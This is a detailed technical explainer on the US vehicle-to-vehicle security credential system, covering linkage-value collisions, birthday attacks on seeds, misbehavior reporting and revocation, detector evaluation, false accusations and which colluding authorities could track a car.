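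Brecht and colleagues estimate the risk that two values coincide for 250 million cars with 40 certificates a week each, twice the minimum number. That puts 10 billion values in use at once, which form 10^10 × 10^10 / 2 = 5 × 10^19 pairs. Dividing by the 4.7 × 10^21 possible values gives about 0.011 expected coincidences a week, or one every 94 weeks. Their own estimate is one every 64 weeks. They squared the rounded number of values to get 2^66 pairs but did not divide by two, so their estimate is somewhat too pessimistic.

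Most coincidences do no harm, because neither car is revoked. If 1 percent of cars were revoked, about 2 percent of coincidences would involve a revoked car and an innocent one, since either car could be the revoked one. That is about one harmful case every 90 years, close to the designers' estimate of less than one every 100 years. With only 10,000 revoked cars, there would be less than one every 20,000 years. The innocent driver would lose one of 40 certificates until the end of the week.

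Trabucco and colleagues consider a 9-byte value too short. They calculate a collision risk of about one in a million per week and want at least 85 bits, which by their formula would reduce the risk to about 2^-32, a level they regard as cryptographically negligible. But their formula counts only pairs of revoked cars, and a collision between two revoked cars does no harm. A collision between a revoked car and an innocent one does, and there are about 200 times as many of those pairs. By their own standard, the value would need about 92 bits.

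But that standard seems too strict here. Cryptographers demand negligible probabilities where a single coincidence would break a system or where an attacker could search for one. The PCA sets the linkage value, so a driver can't choose it, and at worst a coincidence leaves a car with 39 usable certificates for a week.

Longer values would also use more radio capacity, because cars broadcast them with their certificates. The current 9 bytes make up about 8 percent of the 117 bytes NHTSA expected for a certificate. *Pseudorandom pseudonym implicit certificates for network-efficient V2X communications* (Trabucco and Ferretti, 2026) calls this a significant overhead and proposes certificates without linkage values. The scheme does not support linkage authorities separate from the certificate authority, so it saves the bytes by giving up the division of knowledge.

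### Guessing one secret out of billions

The SCMS uses 128-bit seeds, so finding one particular seed takes up to 2^128 guesses. Finding any one of many seeds takes fewer guesses if each guess can be tested against all of them at once. Simplicio and colleagues found that the SCMS allows this in two places. They call the attacks birthday attacks because in a group of 23 people two probably share a birthday, although any particular pair probably does not.

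One attack recovers seeds from half-values. For certificate number 1, an authority encrypts the same input (its own identifier and the number 1) for every car in every week, changing only the key. An attacker can therefore encrypt that input once under a guessed seed and compare the result with every half-value collected for certificate number 1. According to the patent, an attacker with 2^m half-values who makes 2^n guesses will probably find a match once m + n reaches 128.

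An authority that serves 250 million cars for ten years will have produced about 130 billion (2^37) half-values for certificate number 1. The attacker then needs 2^91 guesses instead of 2^128. At a trillion guesses a second, that would take about 80 million years instead of 10^19 years. Because the SCMS keeps only 9 bytes of each AES output, many of the matches will be false, but the attacker can rule them out by checking other half-values that come from the same seed.

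The PCA can mount this attack because it decrypts every half-value as part of its work, while outsiders see only the combination of the two halves in certificates. With the seed from just one linkage authority, the PCA could compute that authority's half-values for the car in all later weeks, find them in its own records, and so link the car's certificates. The attack would let the PCA compute what it would otherwise have to get from a dishonest linkage authority.

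The other attack uses the seeds on the public revocation list to uncover a car's past. All cars served by an authority share one hash rule, so an attacker can start from random numbers and compute long chains of seeds in advance. If a published seed appears in one of these chains, the number before it is very probably the car's seed for the previous week. The patent's condition for success is similar, in that the number of published seeds multiplied by the number of hashes computed must reach about 2^128. With 10,000 revoked cars, this takes more than 2^114 hashes.

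According to the patent, outsiders can also mount this attack because the revocation list is public. But an outsider who recovers one authority's earlier seed still can't compute any linkage value without the other authority's half. The attack would have to succeed against both authorities for the same car, which takes about 2^121 hashes per authority if 10,000 cars are on the list. The main threat is again the PCA, which could use a single recovered seed to find a revoked car's older certificates in its records.

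Neither attack is feasible today, but the safety margin shrinks with every car an authority serves and with every revocation, and the system is meant to run for decades. According to the patent, an authority might have to retire after serving a certain number of cars.

Simplicio and colleagues counter both attacks by making every hash calculation different, and the patent gives the details. Each calculation includes a 96-bit "security string" that occurs only once in the system. It consists of the authority's identifier, a number for the car's chain, the week, and the position of the value within the week. Hashes also replace the AES encryption. An attacker can then test each guess against only one value, so having billions of targets no longer helps. If the chain numbers are also unpredictable, nobody can start computing before the number appears on a revocation list.

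This adds almost no computing time for receivers, because the seed and the string together still fit in one 512-bit block, which SHA-256 processes in a single step. The list gets longer, though, because receivers need the strings to repeat the calculation. Most of each string is known or the same for many cars, but the 40-bit chain number is not, and each entry needs two chain numbers. That adds about 10 bytes to each 40-byte entry, so a list of 10,000 cars would grow from 400 KB to about 500 KB.

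## How is a misbehaving car identified and removed?

The misbehavior authority (MA) decides which cars to remove, but it has to ask other offices for the records that show which certificates belong to the same car and for the seeds it needs for the revocation list. Brecht and colleagues illustrate the process with a tampered car that reports itself three meters to the left of its true position. On a two-lane road, the car appears to be in the oncoming lane, and approaching cars warn their drivers about a collision that isn't going to happen.

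### Reporting

A car that receives suspicious messages saves them and puts them in a misbehavior report. The second part of USDOT's *Introduction to Security Credential Management System (SCMS)* gives the example of a car that claims to be going 300 miles an hour. In the pilot deployments, receivers generated a report when a message broke certain limits. A three-meter shift in a car's reported position might not break any simple limit, so the false alert has to raise suspicion.

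The designers had not settled the format of a report. Brecht and colleagues expected it to contain the suspicious messages and their certificates, along with the reporter's pseudonym certificate and signature. CAMP also considered including randomly chosen messages, which it called a casual report.

A report also shows that the reporter was within radio range of the suspect at a certain time, so the reporting car encrypts it so that only the MA can read it. The location obscurer proxy strips the network addresses and passes the report to the registration authority (RA), which forwards it to the MA. The RA accepts reports only from devices that authenticate with their enrollment certificate, so it knows which car filed a report but cannot read the contents. The MA can read the report but sees the reporter only under a pseudonym.

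The order in which reports arrive could also help identify the reporter. If a commuter's car uploaded five reports when it got online in the evening, and they reached the MA one after another, the MA could guess that they came from one car and connect the five locations into a route. The RA prevents this by mixing reports from many cars and forwarding them individually. CAMP set the threshold for mixing at 10,000 reports or one day's worth, the same as for certificate requests, and left the SCMS Manager to reconsider that number for production.

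As with certificate requests, the reports shuffled together in a small deployment might come from only a few cars. Shuffling also can't hide that two reports signed with the same pseudonym certificate came from one car.

Some reports never arrive. A car that is short of memory may delete unsent reports after a week.

### Do the certificates belong to one car?

As reports accumulate, the MA's software picks out certificates that need a closer look. Suppose the tampered car drove for an hour and changed certificates every five minutes. The reports could then contain 12 different certificates, and the MA can't tell from them whether one car lied for an hour or 12 cars each had a brief fault. It finds out as follows:

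1. The MA sends the pseudonym certificate authority (PCA) a signed request with the linkage values of the suspicious certificates.
2. The PCA returns the two encrypted half-values behind each linkage value.
3. The MA picks one of the two linkage authorities (LAs), sends it that authority's half-values for two of the certificates, and asks whether they belong to the same car.
4. The LA answers yes or no.

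One LA is enough, because each LA derives all of its half-values for a car from a single chain of seeds.

Brecht and colleagues don't explain how an LA recognizes a half-value that it encrypted for the PCA. CAMP's LAs encrypt with a secret key that they share with the PCA, and the same key decrypts, so the LA can presumably decrypt the half-value itself and look it up in its own records. For 300 million cars with 1,040 certificates a year, the half-values take up about 2.8 terabytes a year, which fits on one disk. If an implementation used public-key encryption instead, only the PCA could decrypt the half-value, but the LA could keep a copy of every encrypted value it sent and search those for a match.

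The current standard doesn't settle the question either. IEEE publishes an interface file with standard 1609.2.1 for messages between an LA and the MA, but it is just an empty placeholder, because cars don't use these messages. The file for messages between the MA and the RA is empty too. As far as these files go, each provider can choose how the MA requests information and how much an answer reveals.

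The number of questions the MA must ask the LA depends on the answers. If all 12 certificates belong to one car, the MA can confirm it with 11 questions, comparing the first certificate with each of the others. If they belong to 12 different cars, it has to compare every pair to be sure, which takes 66 questions. Brecht and colleagues mention a possible extension in which the MA submits many half-values at once and the LA reveals how they are related. That would take fewer questions but give the MA more information per answer. They describe what LAs should be allowed to reveal, and when, as a research question.

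### Revocation

Suppose the LA confirms that the 12 certificates belong to one car, and the MA concludes that the car is misbehaving. It needs only one of the certificates to remove the car:

1. The MA sends the PCA the certificate's linkage value in a signed request. The PCA returns the hash of the RA's original request for that certificate, and the RA's network address.
2. The MA sends the hash to the RA in another signed request. The RA looks up which car the request was for and adds that car's enrollment certificate to its internal blacklist. It does not reveal the enrollment certificate to the MA.
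3. The RA returns the addresses of the two LAs and, for each, a label for the car's chain of seeds.
4. The MA sends each LA its label. Each LA returns its seed for the current week and its own identifier.
5. The MA adds the two seeds to the certificate revocation list (CRL), signs the list and publishes it.

The label is the car's encrypted initial seed, which the RA also uses to order more half-values. The privacy of the car's earlier trips therefore depends on the LAs releasing only the current seeds.

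Only the RA can blacklist a car, because no other office can match the request hash to a device. The public list may not need the RA, because an LA that can recognize a half-value, as it must during the investigation, could find the seed from it without a label. The MA, the PCA and the two LAs could then list a car without the RA, even though the procedure requires its involvement.

Cars download the list from the CRL store without identifying themselves, but CAMP requires them to check that the store is genuine. An impostor could otherwise hand out old lists, which would still have valid signatures. A receiver has to process a new list within a minute and then discard messages from any car on it. If a new list omits an earlier entry, the receiver must keep applying that entry for at least another week, in case someone left it out by mistake.

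A car that finds itself on the revocation list must stop sending the type of message the revocation covers, though it may still receive messages. The owner of a tampered car could disable this check, so the system relies on other cars to reject its messages.

| Step | Who takes part | What they learn | What the MA learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | RA | Which device filed a report, but not its contents | The suspicious messages, with their times and places, and the pseudonym certificates of both cars |
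| Request for half-values | PCA | Which certificates are under suspicion | Encrypted half-values that it cannot read |
| Comparison | One LA | Whether two of its half-values belong to one car, but not which certificates they are in | Whether two certificates belong to one car |
| Request for the hash | PCA | Which certificate the MA is acting on | The request hash and the RA's address |
| Blacklisting | RA | Which enrolled device has misbehaved, but not where or how | The LAs' addresses and the two labels |
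| Release of seeds | Both LAs | Which chain of seeds belongs to a revoked car | The car's two seeds for the current week |
| Publication | Anyone with the list | Which messages come from the revoked car, from the current week on | Nothing new |

The RA may learn more than the table shows. It knows which device it has just blacklisted, and a new entry appears on the public list soon afterwards. If the MA revokes only a few cars that day, the RA can guess which entry belongs to the device and recognize that device on the road.

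### How long removal takes

The published procedure sets no deadline for an investigation, and USDOT advises anyone deploying these systems to ask their provider how long it takes to get from a report to a published list. Under CAMP's parameters, the RA can hold a report for up to a day before forwarding it, and a new list comes out daily. So even if the MA decided instantly, the entry could appear about two days after the upload.

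The reporting and receiving cars can add further delay. If they connect to the SCMS only once a week, the minimum USDOT gives for keeping certificates topped up, the reporter could take a week to upload its report and a receiver could take another week to download the list. That brings the total to about 16 days, plus the investigation, before the last receivers reject the tampered car.

Roadside units could broadcast the list to passing cars, which would shorten the final step. But no standard for doing so existed when USDOT produced the course. The list is large, and the radio protocols have no built-in way to split it into pieces and reassemble them.

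### Linking, excluding and naming

During the investigation, the MA links certificates, meaning it learns that several belong to one car. It needs the PCA and one LA to do this, and it learns only about the certificates it submits. To exclude the car through revocation, the MA needs the PCA, the RA and both LAs. Revocation also lets anyone with the revocation list recognize the car's messages and link them.

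After the MA removes the car with the three-meter shift, it still doesn't know which car it was or who owns it. The RA could identify the enrollment certificate, but that certificate belongs to a device and doesn't name the owner. To identify the owner, someone would also need records of which vehicle contains the device and who registered that vehicle. The published procedure doesn't require either record.

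Many pseudonym systems are also meant to let authorized parties find the real identity behind a pseudonym for specific reasons, possibly only when several of them cooperate (Barbera 2025, *Formal Security Verification of a Standard Protocol for V2X Communications*). The SCMS doesn't need this because its purpose is to get false messages off the road, and excluding the car is enough for that. A system meant to fine or prosecute drivers would need their names.

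Keeping the car's identity from the MA depends on the RA following the rules, because no cryptography prevents the RA from giving the MA the enrollment certificate.

The distinction also matters for stolen cars. An owner might want the police to find the car, which would require linking and naming, but would gain little from excluding it. According to USDOT, theft is not normally a reason to revoke a car, because a stolen car can still cause a crash, so other cars should keep receiving its safety messages. Some deployments may want only vehicles under their own control to send messages, and USDOT advises them to arrange this with their provider in advance.

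### Which safeguards are requirements?

The investigation gives the MA a way to link certificates, and the half-values behind an honest driver's certificate look the same as those behind a suspect's. Limits on the MA's questions therefore have to come from the offices that answer them. Brecht and colleagues strongly recommend three measures:

- The PCA and the LAs should demand proof that each request really comes from the MA, such as a digital signature.
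- They should limit both the number of requests and the amount of information they return.
- They should record every request, and someone should audit the records regularly.

They don't suggest a number for the limit. Choosing one is hard because, as the tampered car example shows, an honest investigation of 12 certificates can take from 11 to 66 questions. A yes-or-no answer reveals little by itself, but an MA that can ask unlimited questions could link many certificates.

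CAMP's specification is worded more strongly, using "shall" for its requirements, but it covered only the version built for the pilot sites. *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), from the 5G Automotive Association (5GAA), an industry group, includes a newer attempt at common rules, a draft certificate policy, and explains that North America has no commonly accepted policy yet.

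| Safeguard or duty | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cars encrypt reports to the MA | CAMP | Required |
| The proxy removes network addresses | CAMP | Required |
| The RA shuffles reports | CAMP | Required, but the batch size is provisional |
| The MA signs its requests to the PCA and RA | Brecht and colleagues | Part of the described procedure |
| The PCA and LAs demand proof that a request comes from the MA | Brecht and colleagues | Strongly recommended |
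| The PCA and LAs limit requests and answers | Brecht and colleagues | Strongly recommended |
| The PCA and LAs keep audited logs | Brecht and colleagues | Strongly recommended |
| A separate organization runs the MA | Brecht and colleagues | Listed as a requirement, but worded as "should" |
| Certificate providers cooperate with MAs | 5GAA | Required in the draft |
| MAs support each other's revocation requests | 5GAA | Recommended in the draft |

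The rules for sending reports are firm requirements, and they protect the car that files a report. The measures that would protect the reported car, and everyone else whose certificates the MA could ask about, are mostly advice. Brecht and colleagues want the MA separate from the RA, the PCA and the LAs, because an MA that ran one of them could bypass the restrictions on its investigations. The 5GAA draft, however, lets a participant take on several roles unless the policy explicitly prohibits it, and its list of what one provider may operate includes all of these authorities.

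The draft also assumes several MAs, whereas Brecht and colleagues designed the system around exactly one. With several commercial providers, the tampered car and the cars that report it may have certificates from different companies, so the MAs must cooperate. Under the draft, an MA should provide linking information for reported certificates, but that clause doesn't specify who should receive it. Each additional recipient weakens the restriction on linking.

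### Getting a car back on the road

The same procedure would remove an honest driver whose position sensor was badly installed. Brecht and colleagues describe four ways to restore a device's standing:

- Reinstatement: the RA takes the old enrollment certificate off its blacklist.
- Re-issuance: the device gets a new enrollment certificate for the same public key and keeps its pseudonym certificates.
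- Re-establishment: someone verifies the device's integrity remotely, and the device then uses its old enrollment certificate to request a new one.
- Re-bootstrapping: the device is wiped, as in a factory reset, and goes through the initial setup again.

They advise against the first two in all cases. A car on the revocation list may use only the last, which gives it a new enrollment certificate. The car can then request certificates based on new seeds instead of the published ones.

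Bootstrapping has to happen in a secure environment, so the owner probably has to take the car to a workshop. Brecht and colleagues leave the SCMS Manager to set guidelines that keep revocations correct and fair, but they describe no way for a driver to appeal. USDOT treats appeals as an open question that deployers should raise with their provider, and gives the example of a car whose fault is fixed by a software update while its revocation is under way. It also suggests asking whether the supplier of a badly configured device could be told to fix it before anyone files a report.

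### Separate revocation series

Certificates that don't need to hide the sender, such as those of roadside units, have no linkage values and go through a shorter procedure that doesn't involve the LAs. The MA gets the request hash from the PCA and asks the RA for the hashes of the device's other unexpired certificates. The PCA uses those hashes to find the certificates, and the MA lists a shortened hash of each one. If pseudonym certificates worked this way, the MA could link them without an LA.

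An attacker who took over the signer of the revocation list could do great damage, so the SCMS divides revocations into series. Each certificate includes its series and the authority responsible for revoking it, and receivers check it only against that series. Brecht and colleagues expected different authorities to handle different fleets or types of device, and some series to need updating more often than others. A compromised signer could then falsely revoke only the devices under its own jurisdiction.

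CAMP's pilot version separated less than that. One signer handled four series:

- vehicles' pseudonym certificates
- most of the SCMS's own offices
- roadside units and vehicles' identification certificates
- enrollment certificates

The root authority kept a fifth series for itself, with which it could revoke the list signer, the MA and the policy generator.

An attacker with only the signer's key would find it hard to revoke a chosen car's pseudonym certificates, because cars check these certificates by linkage value. The attacker would need the car's seeds from both LAs, and made-up seeds would almost certainly match no car. The series for the SCMS's own offices would be easier to abuse, because its entries are hashes of certificates that are not secret. CAMP requires a car to stop using all the certificates it got from a revoked PCA, so one false entry could silence every car that PCA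 served. The root authority could then revoke the signer, but the false entry would already be in circulation.

Dividing the series among several signers would limit the damage, but cars would have to obtain more lists. Brecht and colleagues solve this with the central CRL store, which combines all current lists into one file for download.

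## How reliable is the evidence that a car is misbehaving?

A valid signature proves that a certified device sent a message and that nobody altered it, but not that the contents are true. Receiving cars therefore check each message against their other data and report suspicious ones. The misbehavior authority (MA) then analyzes reports from many cars together. Researchers have tested the cars' checks mostly in simulated traffic, where a far larger share of cars send false data than anyone expects on real roads. The standards specify little about how the MA should analyze the reports.

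### Checks in the receiving car

The European standards body ETSI sorts the checks into five classes in its misbehavior report specification, TS 103 759, which it last updated in January 2026.

| What the car compares the message with | Example of a failed check | What the report must include |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the message itself | A speed too high for that type of vehicle | The message |
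| Earlier messages from the same sender | A change of position that doesn't fit the claimed speed | At least two messages |
| A map or other local knowledge | A position inside a building | The message, and possibly a reference to the map |
| The car's own sensors | A position that radar or lidar contradicts | The message, and possibly the sensor readings |
| Messages from other senders, or of another type | Two vehicles in the same place | At least two messages |

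The tampered car from the previous section, which reports itself three meters to the left, would pass most of these checks because its speed, heading and movement are consistent. A map might show that it is driving against the direction of its lane, but only if the map and the reported position are accurate to within a lane. The check for overlapping vehicles works only while another equipped car is where the tampered car claims to be.

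Most checks need a threshold, and the reporting format sets some of these thresholds. For example, in a module that Denis Filatov committed to ETSI's code repository, a car may report a sender for transmitting too often if two of the sender's messages are less than 80 percent of the specified interval apart. ETSI lets implementers decide whether a failed check leads to a report. Cars from different manufacturers could therefore respond differently to the same message, so the number of reports the MA gets will depend partly on which makes of car were nearby.

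### Faults and attacks look alike

ETSI's definition of misbehavior covers false information that a device sends on purpose or by accident. A receiver often can't tell which, because a broken part can produce the same message as a deliberate lie. The three-meter shift could come from tampering or from a badly installed position sensor.

Other drivers get the same false warning whatever the cause, but the cause matters for choosing a remedy. ETSI lists software updates and in-person repairs as alternatives to revocation. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024) proposes matching the remedy to the severity of the misbehavior. Faults can also affect many cars at once. If a bad software update made 100,000 cars fail the same check on one day, revoking them all would take 100,000 list entries, ten times the 10,000 that the SCMS designers assumed each car could store.

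A pattern over time may reveal intent, for example if a car sends false positions only at busy intersections. But an attacker who knows what investigators look for can imitate a fault.

### Why the MA's analysis is still open

Henry (2019) wrote in *Misbehavior Detection in V2X Communications*, a paper from the security company ESCRYPT, that the MA's method for deciding whether reports amount to misbehavior was undefined and an active area of research. The MA could group reports by place or look for distinctive features in the messages. It could then ask the other offices which certificates belong together, as described in the previous section. ETSI's specification includes an example architecture in which one component determines which device was at fault and another determines what happened and how serious it was, but it doesn't give an algorithm for either.

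There are good reasons to wait. According to Henry, no complete list of misbehaviors exists, and new applications will bring new kinds, so cars need checks that manufacturers can update. ETSI requires a report format that can accommodate new checks, and expects that machine learning may eventually replace some of the simple ones. Attackers could also use a fixed public rule to learn exactly how far they could go without triggering it. But outsiders can't test an unpublished method, so nearly all the experimental evidence is about the checks in the cars.

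The MA also has to work out who started an incident. Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, simulated an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles, 374 of them attackers. In one recorded sequence, a car reacted to a false message and then affected another car by truthfully reporting its own changed movement. An MA that received reports only from the end of such a chain could suspect the wrong car. The experiment measured how attacks spread through traffic, not how often a detector would catch them.

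### The simulated datasets

Until 2018, researchers usually tested their detectors on their own private simulations, so nobody could compare the results. *VeReMi* (van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018) introduced the first shared dataset. It contains 225 simulations of 100 seconds of Luxembourg traffic, with varying traffic density, type of attack and share of attackers (10, 20 or 30 percent). The busiest runs had about 500 vehicles. Each attacker falsified its position in one of five ways.

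They compared four simple checks:

- The range check flags a sender that claims to be too far away for its radio to reach the receiver.
- The sudden-appearance check flags an unknown sender that first appears close by.
- The speed check flags a sender whose change of position doesn't match its claimed speed.
- The distance check flags a sender that has hardly moved.

No check worked against every attack. The range and speed checks easily caught cars that broadcast random positions, an attack that van der Heijden and colleagues likened to a broken GPS. The distance check looks for cars that barely move, so it caught cars that pretended to have stopped but never caught cars that broadcast random positions, which are almost always far apart. The speed check also flagged honest cars braking for traffic lights, because their speed changed between messages.

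All four checks did poorly against cars that added the same offset, about 290 meters, to every position. The speed and distance checks failed because the car's movement from one message to the next was correct. In dense traffic where 30 percent of cars were attackers, only 30 percent of the messages the distance check flagged were false, no better than flagging messages at random. The three-meter shift is the same attack on a much smaller scale and would be harder for the range check to catch.

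Van der Heijden and colleagues also argued that accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a misleading way to score a detector when attacks are rare, because a detector that never flags anything would almost always be right. They preferred precision, the share of flagged messages that are really false, and recall, the share of false messages that the detector flags.

A 2020 extension added sensor errors and attacks on speed, timing and identity, according to the overview in VeReMi's *Datasets*. The extension has 19 types of misbehavior, and 30 percent of its vehicles misbehave. It doesn't label which messages are false, so users must derive the labels themselves, as *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) did by comparing each transmitted value with the true one. Groups that label messages differently can get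 different scores for the same detector.

*VeReMi NextGen* (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026) presents a labeled successor dataset with city and highway traffic from Ingolstadt, three driving styles, 15 attacks and a 20 percent share of attackers. The training and test data come from separate parts of the area, so a detector can't score well by memorizing local roads. The attacks proved harder to detect than those in the 2020 extension, which suggests that earlier results were somewhat too optimistic. However, the training and test data contain the same 15 attacks, so a score on the standard split doesn't show how well a detector handles a new one.

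### Recent detectors

Most published detectors assume that the receiver gets complete data, but on the road, buildings and trucks block signals and sensors fail. Sedar and Kalalas (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, removed between 1 and 20 percent of the values from VeReMi data. Their detector, trained by reinforcement learning, did better than XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, on every type of misbehavior they tested. With 20 percent of values missing at random, it had an accuracy of 0.92 against cars that sent random positions and 0.82 against cars that always sent the same position. The F-scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.86 and 0.88 respectively.

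These figures don't show how often the detector would flag an honest car. For the random positions, if 30 percent of the samples were false, rounding alone makes the figures consistent with any false-alarm rate from zero to about 8 percent. For the constant positions, an accuracy of 0.82 and an F-score of 0.88 can both occur only if more than half of the samples were misbehavior, whereas almost all messages on a real road would be honest.

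The detector was also highly susceptible to attackers who exploited gaps in the data. Sedar and Kalalas replaced missing data with false values close to typical ones, so that they looked like ordinary incomplete data. When the attacker instead suppressed data that would otherwise have been complete, the detector's performance declined more gradually than XGBoost's.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested attack detectors on traffic from ordinary computer networks. Four detectors with near-perfect accuracy on known attacks missed between 24 and 77 percent of the traffic from attack types absent from their training data. Two others, trained only on normal traffic, did not close the gap when they could flag at most 1 percent of normal traffic.

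Cars may be an easier case, because a vehicle must obey the laws of physics, and checks based on those laws don't need examples of attacks. But the constant offset in VeReMi also obeys the laws of physics, and it defeated the simple checks. Until someone tests detectors on attacks left out of training, it is reasonable to assume that they will miss a substantial share of new attacks.

### How many honest cars would the system flag?

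Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of 250 million cars, or 25,000, misbehaves during a year, and that other cars and the Misbehavior Authority together catch 95 percent of the misbehaving cars, or 23,750. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. The number of honest cars flagged depends on the false-alarm rate, which here means the chance that the system flags a given honest car during the year.

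| False-alarm rate per year | Honest cars flagged | Share of flagged cars that really misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 million | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 250,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 25,000 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 2,500 | 90% |

A false-alarm rate of 1 percent looks good in a simulation where 30 percent of cars are attackers, because about 98 percent of the cars the system flags are guilty. In a fleet of 250 million cars with very few attackers, more than 99 percent of the flagged cars would be honest. Even a rate of 0.01 percent would flag 25,000 honest cars, more than twice the 10,000 revocation entries that each receiver is guaranteed to have room for.

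Detectors check individual messages, which makes the requirement much stricter. A car driven for an hour a day sends about 36,000 messages. If one receiver checked each message and wrongly flagged one in a million, an honest car would trigger about 13 false alarms a year, and the whole fleet would trigger 9 million a day. In practice the errors would cluster around certain faults and places, but the MA still can't act on a single alarm.

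Requiring reports from several cars gives weaker protection against false accusations when many cars are listening. If each receiver has a 1 percent chance of wrongly reporting a passing car, and errors are independent, the chance that three particular receivers all do so is one in a million. But a car in traffic may pass a hundred receivers, and the chance that at least three of them wrongly report it is about 8 percent. The MA therefore needs to know how many receivers heard the car and found nothing wrong, which ordinary misbehavior reports don't include. The "casual reports" of randomly chosen messages that CAMP considered could provide some of this information.

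Witnesses' errors are also not independent. If an honest car's position is wrong because tall buildings reflect the satellite signals, every receiver nearby may report the car. Receivers that use the same outdated map may also all make the same mistake.

### Tests on real roads

Some projects have moved beyond simulation. *SECREDAS* (2023) describes tests with automated vehicles and roadside sensors at an intersection in Helmond, the Netherlands. The project staged attacks, such as a hacked on-board camera, and tested defenses against them. *Demonstrate the resilience of mobility services on a real vehicle*, from the French research institute IRT SystemX, reports that the institute and its partners evaluated a detection module under simulated attacks and on real roads.

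Tests like these can show that a defense works against the staged attacks, but measuring its false-alarm rate requires many honest cars in ordinary traffic. Even the Ann Arbor trial, with 2,836 vehicles, would have been too small. If a detector had run throughout that trial with no false alarms, researchers could say with 95 percent confidence only that it would falsely flag less than about 0.1 percent of honest cars over a period of that length. In a fleet of 250 million, that could still mean more than 250,000 honest cars flagged. Researchers can add simulated attacks to honest messages recorded in field trials, which gives them realistic sensor errors, but the number of cars limits this method in the same way.

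### False accusations

A dishonest driver could file false reports to get another car revoked. Henry points out that a car has 20 valid certificates at a time, so it can pose as 20 witnesses. It could pretend to be 20 vehicles in another location and report an honest car for claiming a false position. The MA would receive 20 validly signed reports that appear to come from different cars.

ETSI's rules on evidence make false accusations harder. A report has to include the suspicious messages as the reporter received them, with the sender's signature, so a liar can't invent a message from the victim. If the accusation is that the victim's messages contradict each other, the MA can check this from the messages alone, so an honest car that sends consistent messages is fairly safe from that kind of accusation.

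Other accusations depend on the reporter's word or on messages that the reporter can produce itself. A dishonest reporter can make up a radar reading. It can also sign messages that place a car where the victim is, then report the overlap under another certificate, and all the signatures in that report would be genuine. Even the range check, which needs only one message from the victim, depends on where the reporter was at the time.

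Henry concludes that the MA must investigate the reporters as well as the accused car. Under the question-by-question procedure, checking 20 certificates would take between 19 and 190 questions. An honest driver who had filed only one report would lose little privacy, because the MA would learn only that the other reports came from other cars. If a driver had filed several reports under different certificates, the MA would link those reports and the times and places in them. Henry expects that some drivers who care about privacy would then prefer not to report.

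Linking also doesn't help against several real cars whose owners work together. It does make an attack harder, since an attacker would need 20 devices to produce 20 witnesses.

Henry suggests relying mainly on reports from roadside equipment such as traffic lights, which needs no privacy and has only one valid certificate at a time, but these reports would cover only places that have this equipment. In the US design, the registration authority (RA), which knows which device files each report, could limit the number of reports per device without anyone linking certificates. But a strict limit would also block reports from an honest car that had followed a tampered one for an hour.

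### What the standards require

ETSI requires reporters to sign with a pseudonym certificate and to encrypt the report for the MA. The MA must not be able to connect either car's pseudonym to its long-term identity. This rules out naming but not linking, and the specification mentions that an investigation may involve queries about which pseudonyms belong together. It also lists an optional diagnostic check on the reporter, before reports reach the MA, to establish how reliable its information is.

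The specification doesn't set a minimum number of independent witnesses or require the MA to find out whether several reports came from one car. It says only that the MA should perform "sufficient data analysis" to investigate whether misbehavior occurred.

Reports in CAMP's format for the US pilot sites included more context. According to Henry, a report contained up to ten of the reporter's own signed messages and could include messages from other nearby cars. The MA could use these messages to check whether the reporter was where it claimed to be, although a lying reporter would choose which neighbors' messages to include.

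Henry expected IEEE to adopt CAMP's specifications in standard 1609.2.1, but doubted that the first versions would improve the handling of misbehavior much. The standard's interface files still have no common format for asking a linkage authority whether two reports came from the same car. SAE International, the engineering society that also defines the basic safety message, sets out the US format for misbehavior reports in *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024). ETSI's specification uses SAE's module for reports about basic safety messages, so the US and European formats are at least partly compatible.

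## Which insiders could still track a car or frame it?

The designers of the SCMS aimed to protect drivers from any single untrustworthy office. *Blockchain-based Trust Management in Security Credential Management System for Vehicular Network* (2025) describes the adversary as "honest-but-curious", meaning it follows the procedure but tries to learn what it can from the data it handles. Two offices that pool their records can get around the protection, and one office that breaks the rules can do some damage alone.

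### What two offices could learn together

Brecht and colleagues forbid one organization from running two offices if their combined records would show which pseudonym certificates belong to a device. The table shows the combinations they rule out, then one not on their list, the registration authority (RA) with a single linkage authority (LA).

| Offices that pool their records | Can they link a car's certificates? | Can they tell which device used a certificate? | Can they see where a device connects from? |
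|---|---|---|---|
| RA and PCA | Yes, all of them | Yes | No |
| PCA and either LA | Yes, all of them | No | No |
| Both LAs | Yes, all of them | No | No |
| Proxy and RA | No | No | Yes |
| Proxy and MA | Only through the MA's usual requests | No | Possibly, for cars that file reports |
| MA and RA | Yes, if the PCA releases the request hashes | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| MA and PCA | Yes, if an LA answers their questions | No | No |
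| MA and either LA | Yes, if the PCA releases the half-values | No | No |
| RA and one LA | No | No | No |

Linking certificates does not by itself show where a car went, so most of these pairs would also need recordings from receivers along the road. Only the MA gets drivers' messages as part of its work, and it gets only those in misbehavior reports.

The RA and the PCA are the most dangerous pair because both keep the hash of each certificate request. Together they can trace a certificate to its device, or a device to all its certificates.

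The PCA needs only one LA's help to link certificates, because it already decrypts both half-values for each certificate and the LA knows which of its own half-values belong together. OnBoard Security's *Method and system for secure connected vehicle communication*, a patent on linkage values, points out that a disgruntled LA employee could pass this information to the PCA without getting caught.

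The two LAs could link certificates without the PCA. They may not know at first which of LA1's chains goes with which of LA2's, but they could match a car's two chains from one overheard certificate. For each of LA1's 300 million chains, they would compute the half of the certificate's linkage value that LA2 would have had to supply, then look for it in LA2's records for that week. A certificate doesn't show which of the week's 20 it is, so this takes up to 6 billion lookups. The chance of a false match is about 1 in 2,600, and after a true match they can recognize the car in any week.

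Without the other LA's half, the RA and one LA together can't tell which car a certificate's linkage value belongs to. The RA passed that half to the PCA in encrypted form and can't read it.

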